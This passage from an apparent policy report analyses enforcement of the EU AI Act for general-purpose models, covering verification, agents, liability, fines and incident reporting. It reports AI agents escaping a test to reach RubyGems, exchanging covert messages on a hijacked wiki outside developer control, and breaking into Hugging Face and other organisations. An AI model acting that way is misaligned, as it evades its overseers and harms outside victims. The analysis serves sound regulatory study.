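In November 2026, three organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) published an open letter to the EU's heads of government. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also signed. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories argue that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to verify those claims, for instance about compute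 and test results.

An inspector could check a compute estimate against records of chips, running time and electricity. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, should have hardware logs that imply roughly the same figure. Officials could check a test result by rerunning a sample of the tests on the same version of the model, with the same tools and computing budget. If the company says that Heron fails at a certain kind of attack but it succeeds in the officials' rerun, the company's testing or reporting was flawed.

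The Commission already has most of the legal powers for this. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that if the documents it requests don't provide enough information, it can evaluate the model itself. The Act also lets it appoint independent experts to do this and request access to source code. The Commission is shorter of staff than of legal powers, which is why the letter asks for capacity.

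A developer's employees and contractors can also report a breach to the AI Office through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions there, while remaining anonymous. The inbox is more likely to expose a false declaration than the complaints channel for firms that build on a model, because those firms must identify themselves and can rarely see training logs or internal tests. Neither channel can replace routine checks, because a company may also be sincerely wrong about its own model.

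The present rules do not require an outside audit every year. A revised Code could introduce the requirement for its signatories, but only an amendment to the Act could impose it on every developer in the upper tier.

### AI agents

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act is poorly suited to AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision. The Act's rules assume that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company in the supply chain has a recognisable role.

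Their main illustration is Anthropic's attempt to have Claude run a vending machine. In the first experiment, the agent sold metal cubes below cost, offered to deliver goods in person wearing a blazer, and lost money. Anthropic later repeated the test with better models and oversight. Results improved in its own office, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same set-up lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The test in one office was a poor guide to what would happen in the other. The sums were trivial, but an agent with access to a company's bank account or servers could make more expensive mistakes.

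Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but whether the high-risk rules cover an agent depends on what it is for. An agent that screens job applicants will have to meet those rules once they apply. A general office assistant that can send emails, make payments and change software may not, even though it can do more damage.

The rules for models fill part of this gap. The European Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in whether it designates the model as posing systemic risk. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act itself contains little about malicious use of agents, while the Code requires extensive measures against it.

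Those measures still focus on one model and one developer. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents working together, and testing a single agent might not have revealed what they would do as a group. The hacking tool ARTEX poses a different problem, because its author is not a model provider and the models it runs on may be too small for the upper tier. Much of the danger comes from combining the tool with the models, and no single company has a duty to test that combination.

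Gardhouse and colleagues also expect problems with supervision, because it may be unclear whether the national authority or the AI Office should handle an agent's failure. Gardhouse and Oueslati have ties to The Future Society, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, but the division of responsibility they describe comes from the Act itself.

A revised Code could require model developers to test large groups of agents and to record what those agents do in longer trials, but it could not apply to a company that only builds agents. The Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list without a full legislative procedure, but only within the areas already listed, such as employment and education. General-purpose agents fit none of these areas, so duties for their makers would probably need a new law.

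### Who compensates the victims?

Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets. The Act gives victims no right to compensation, so a person who suffers harm has to rely on other laws.

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. Claimants would still have had to sue under national rules on fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's breach of a duty had led to the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

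The main remaining law at EU level is the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, and a lawyer might argue that Article 55 is such a rule.

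The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not a company's own losses. Suppose a criminal uses Heron to lock a hospital's files, and a patient suffers lasting injury because an operation is delayed. The patient could in principle claim against Heron's developer, but he would have to persuade a court that the model was defective and that the defect contributed to his injury. The hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of restoring its systems. Most known victims of AI-assisted attacks have been organisations, so the directive does not cover much of the damage so far.

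Product liability law also has a gap for unreleased models, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market. Gori raised a related defence with Soares, that the product left the manufacturer's control against its will. He asked whether it should be enough for a developer to say that it did not want an accident, or whether somebody should examine what it did to prevent one. The question was not resolved after the attack because, according to Huxiu, Hugging Face did not publicly pursue OpenAI and instead worked with it on repairs.

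Organisations can still sue for negligence under national law, but the rules differ from country to country, and the developer holds most of the evidence. This matters for prevention as well as fairness, because the maximum fine depends on a developer's turnover, whereas compensation grows with the harm. A developer that expected to pay for a catastrophe would have more reason to prevent one. Neither the Code nor the AI Office can create a right to compensation. Extending that right to organisations, or easing the burden of proof in fault-based claims, would need a new law.

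### Military and national security

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army, an intelligence agency or a private contractor.

The exclusion refers to AI systems, so a developer still has duties for a public model that it also sells to a defence ministry. The ministry's targeting system would be outside the Act, but the developer would still have to assess whether its public model could help with an attack. The developer must also consider misuse by foreign governments, some of which have already used ARTEX. If a contractor uses a military system for civilian work, the Act applies to that use.

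The duties do not cover a model that a company builds solely for an army. Such a model could be very capable and badly protected without the AI Office knowing it exists. An ordinary amendment could not easily close this gap, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Neither the Code nor the Commission's existing powers can help, but governments could pass their own laws or agree on common limits by treaty.

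### Stricter rules in three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that regulate the developers of the largest models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both apply to fewer models than the European rules do.

| | AI Act and Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above which the rules apply | 10^25 FLOP (heavier duties) | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
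| Annual revenue above which the main duties apply | No minimum | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |

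California is stricter than the EU on developers' internal use of their own models. In a provision Pistillo quotes, it requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from this use, which the AI Act never explicitly addresses. The developers must also send the state regular summaries of these assessments and publish their safety frameworks, while the Code requires a public summary only where it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

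New York's main advantage is faster reporting. Developers there have 72 hours to report a fatal incident, compared with ten days under the Code. The Code is faster for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, which developers must report within two days.

Illinois's SB 315 has the strictest rule on outside checks, requiring annual independent audits from 2028. The Code requires outside testing of models, with some exceptions, but does not require a yearly audit of whether a company follows its own safety framework. According to Huxiu, the Illinois law also explicitly covers development, although the main disclosure duties in the state laws begin with deployment.

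The EU can impose much larger fines than California. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, a 3% fine is €600 million, and California could fine a developer that much only by proving hundreds of violations. The AI Office can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market.

The EU could add audits like those in Illinois to the Code, but a developer that refused to sign, as Meta did, would not have to accept them. A firm duty on internal use, like California's, would be safer in the Act itself. Otherwise, the Commission may have to defend its reading of "placing on the market" in court before it can inspect a model that no customer has used.

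## How the duties are enforced

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties of model providers, and the AI Office exercises that power. In the four months after the power took effect on 2 August 2026, the Commission sent several rounds of questions. By early December it had not announced a formal proceeding or a fine.

### From a question to a fine

The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers, which form a rough sequence, for cases where dialogue is not enough.

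| Step | What the Commission can do | Condition | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | It must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline | Ask for more time, giving reasons |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint experts to test it | The documents are insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | Challenge an expert's independence |
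| Measures (Article 93) | Order the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate | Respond beforehand, or offer commitments |
| Fine (Article 101) | Demand up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach | See the file, answer the findings, go to court |

The Commission doesn't have to take the steps in this order. It can fine a company for ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model, even if the company has met all its other duties.

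Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the detailed evaluation rules, which entered into force on 10 August. To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand its parameters and source code, access to the servers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the officials are doing. Otherwise, the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, could record the test questions and train the next version to answer them.

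As written, Article 93 makes it harder to order a safeguard than a recall. The Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model doesn't mention an evaluation, though a court would probably still expect strong evidence for a recall. But the Commission can't order a safeguard unless the Office has the staff to test the model first.

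The Commission can hold a structured dialogue with a provider before ordering any measures. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case, then reopen it if the provider breaks them. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights of EU product-safety law, including a statement of reasons and normally at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect.

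The Commission can order temporary measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens a proceeding if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and a preliminary finding of a breach. This is the closest the rules come to a power to stop a release. To use it in time, however, officials would have to know about the danger before the release, and under the Code of Practice they may not receive the company's report until that day.

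Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The company can see the documents the findings rely on, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the rest if they agree to keep it confidential. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine, and each formal step, such as a new request, restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

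### How large a fine could be

The 3% limit sets the maximum fine for companies with a turnover above €500 million, because 3% of €500 million is €15 million. For smaller companies, the maximum is the fixed €15 million, which would be 15% of turnover for a start-up with a turnover of €100 million.

The law bases the maximum fine on turnover in the preceding financial year. News reports about AI companies often give a run rate instead, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve and can be far higher than the previous year's revenue if the company is growing fast. Alphabet, the parent of Google and its AI laboratory, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025, and three per cent of that is about $12 billion. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* similarly puts Alphabet's maximum fine at more than €9 billion.

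These are maximum fines, and the actual amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. An order to restrict or withdraw a model may cost the developer more than a fine. For example, a developer with an annual turnover of €10 billion, a quarter of it from the EU, could be fined up to €300 million. Losing all its EU sales would cost about €208 million a month, so a withdrawal that stopped those sales would cost more than the maximum fine after about six weeks. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, as happened under earlier EU laws on data protection and cybersecurity.

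### Models released before August 2025

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The deadline is set separately for each model. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Its largest version is well above the compute threshold, but the Commission cannot yet fine Meta for failing to meet the heavier duties for that model. If Meta released a new model of that size today, it would have to comply immediately.

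A company might argue that the grace period until 2027 also covers its 2026 update of an older model, because the Guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one pre-training run as the same model. The argument would not apply to the models that have caused most concern, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5, if the company built them from newer training runs.

### The first requests for information

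The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, whose law firm represents model providers in the EU, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

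One set of questions, on safety and security, covered how companies protect their models, whether independent outsiders evaluate them, and how the companies monitor them after release. The other set went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. Mondaq says that this set alone went to more than 30 companies, whereas The Star gives the same number for all the requests together. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

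The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but a model provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its turnover, according to Mondaq. The title could mislead a company into thinking that it need not answer. Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple" request, though it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer.

By 9 November all the companies asked about safety had replied, according to Virkkunen. She told Portuguese journalists that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on 6 November. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed since.

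Some accounts date the questions about incidents earlier. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported in October that the Office had already sent both companies requests about the summer's break-ins because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. These accounts may describe an earlier round of requests. *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, from the French technology site KultureGeek, says that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November.

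In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. It relied on people familiar with the matter, who said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening a proceeding would not mean either company had broken the law, and the companies could still argue that the Act doesn't cover tests of unreleased models. Bloomberg also expects a proceeding to increase tensions with Donald Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

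### Which incidents the companies reported

Incident reporting is a good early test of enforcement, because officials can check whether a report exists without evaluating a model. The Commission learned of the main incidents of 2026 in different ways.

| Incident | When it happened | What the Commission received |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents got out of a test and reached RubyGems, a service that distributes software | May | No incident report |
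| OpenAI's agents used an abandoned German-language wiki to exchange messages | Spring | An incident report, on a date the Commission will not disclose |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July | A briefing before OpenAI went public |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | From April, disclosed in July | A briefing before Anthropic went public |

The clearest lapse is in the RubyGems case. Soares writes that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not submit a report on the incident, although the Act required one. The wiki case is less clear. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI's leadership had known about the hijacking for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September. Two days later the Commission said it had a report but would not say when OpenAI had sent it, so outsiders cannot tell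 whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires.

When journalists asked Virkkunen in November whether OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents, she answered yes, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. In the same interview, she said that the Commission had no complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Both statements can be true if the companies report some incidents but not all. Her "yes" therefore describes their general practice and does not show compliance, because the duty applies to each serious incident.

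She herself offered one explanation, that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A company may also know about an incident but judge it not serious enough to report, or report late to avoid embarrassment. A fine suits deliberate delay, but an order to monitor agents better would be more useful when a company did not notice what its agents had done.

The wiki incident shows why companies may disagree in good faith about what to report. The agents wrote about 18,000 posts over two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that this does not fit neatly into the Code's categories for security breaches and serious harm. Nobody died, no important service failed, and the site was dormant. But the agents had found a way to communicate outside their developer's control, which was an obvious warning,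 and in July other OpenAI agents exchanged messages while attacking Hugging Face. The Code's deadlines depend mostly on how much damage an incident has done, so a company can leave out the near misses that would help officials prevent future incidents. OpenAI has promised its own framework for disclosing such events, but a revised Code could add a category for them that applies to every signatory.

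In July, Commission officials quoted by The Financial Express said that both companies had told them about the break-ins "bilaterally" before the public knew, and would send more information. These informal briefings were helpful, but they need not cover everything a report under the Code should include, such as the causes and the corrective measures. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September that reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about what the company intends to do.

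If the Commission wanted to fine OpenAI over RubyGems, the company could object that the incident happened in May, before the Commission could impose fines. The Commission could reply that the duty to report had applied since August 2025 and that OpenAI still had not reported the incident after the Commission's powers began. The five-year limit gives the Commission plenty of time to decide.

### Staff, experts and complaints

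In the spring of 2026, about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. This is close to the 36 people in the evaluation unit when enforcement began. A report by Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for stronger enforcement, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. If the figures are comparable, the Office would need to quadruple its safety staff in four years to meet that recommendation.

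Staff numbers matter more for evaluating a model than for reading questionnaire replies. Forty people can compare 30 companies' answers with their published policies. Testing whether a model can attack a well-protected network takes much more work, and AISI needed five months just to build its hardest simulation. The AI Office has sought outside contractors for technical help with AI safety, and the European Commission says one part of the tender is devoted to evaluating AI agents. Mätzler reports that the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

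Another EU body, the cybersecurity agency ENISA, has already begun testing the strongest models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that it had access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to an earlier Mythos model before the Commission could demand it. There seems to be no public case yet of the Commission using Article 92 to force a company to give access to a model. Voluntary access is quicker to arrange, but the company can set the terms and may withhold the version without safeguards.

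The Scientific Panel could supply some of the missing expertise. Besides issuing alerts, its members can act as evaluators, and the Commission can appoint them without the usual public call for applicants. But the Commission must consider whether an expert has worked under contract for any model provider in the previous year. This rule is sensible, but it shrinks an already small pool of evaluators, because many people who know how to test these models learned to do so while working with the providers. Irregular, the security firm that helped OpenAI evaluate GPT-6 Astra, would have difficulty passing this check.

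Complaints could make up for some of the Office's lack of staff, but most people cannot use the formal channels to complain about a model. Help Net Security explains that the general complaints tool excludes the duties in Articles 53 to 55, which leaves only the channel for companies that build on a model and the inbox for whistleblowers. Volunteers whose wiki has been taken over by an AI agent can use neither, unless they build products on the same model. They can write to the Commission like anyone else, but it would be easy to give victims of an incident their own channel.

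### Are information requests enough?

Asked about Dario Amodei's proposal to slow AI development, a Commission spokesperson told journalists that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, Soares reports. On 11 September, Regnier said more bluntly that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case.

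Most critics agree that the powers exist but doubt that the Commission will use them. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the first requests a necessary step but wrote that "information requests on their own are not enough to enforce the AI Act". Brando Benifei wants the Office to have more political backing and technical expertise. Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code's safety chapter, has signed an open letter urging the Commission to make full use of its powers, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia.

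It is too early to call the requests a failure. A regulator has to establish the facts before it can defend a decision in court, and four months is not long to do that when companies like OpenAI and Anthropic can afford to contest every weakness in the evidence. However, the Commission had been in dialogue with providers for a year before it could fine anyone, which should have given it a head start, and in November it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been.

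The Commission could most easily show that the duties are enforceable by acting against companies that have not published a training-data summary. Anyone can check whether a summary exists, and the AI Office wouldn't have to test a model or settle whether the Act covers unreleased models. If a company sells a recent model in Europe and still has no summary months after a formal request, the Commission would find it hard to blame inaction on a lack of staff. Enforcing this duty would show that the Commission is willing to use its powers, but not that it can judge whether a model is dangerous.
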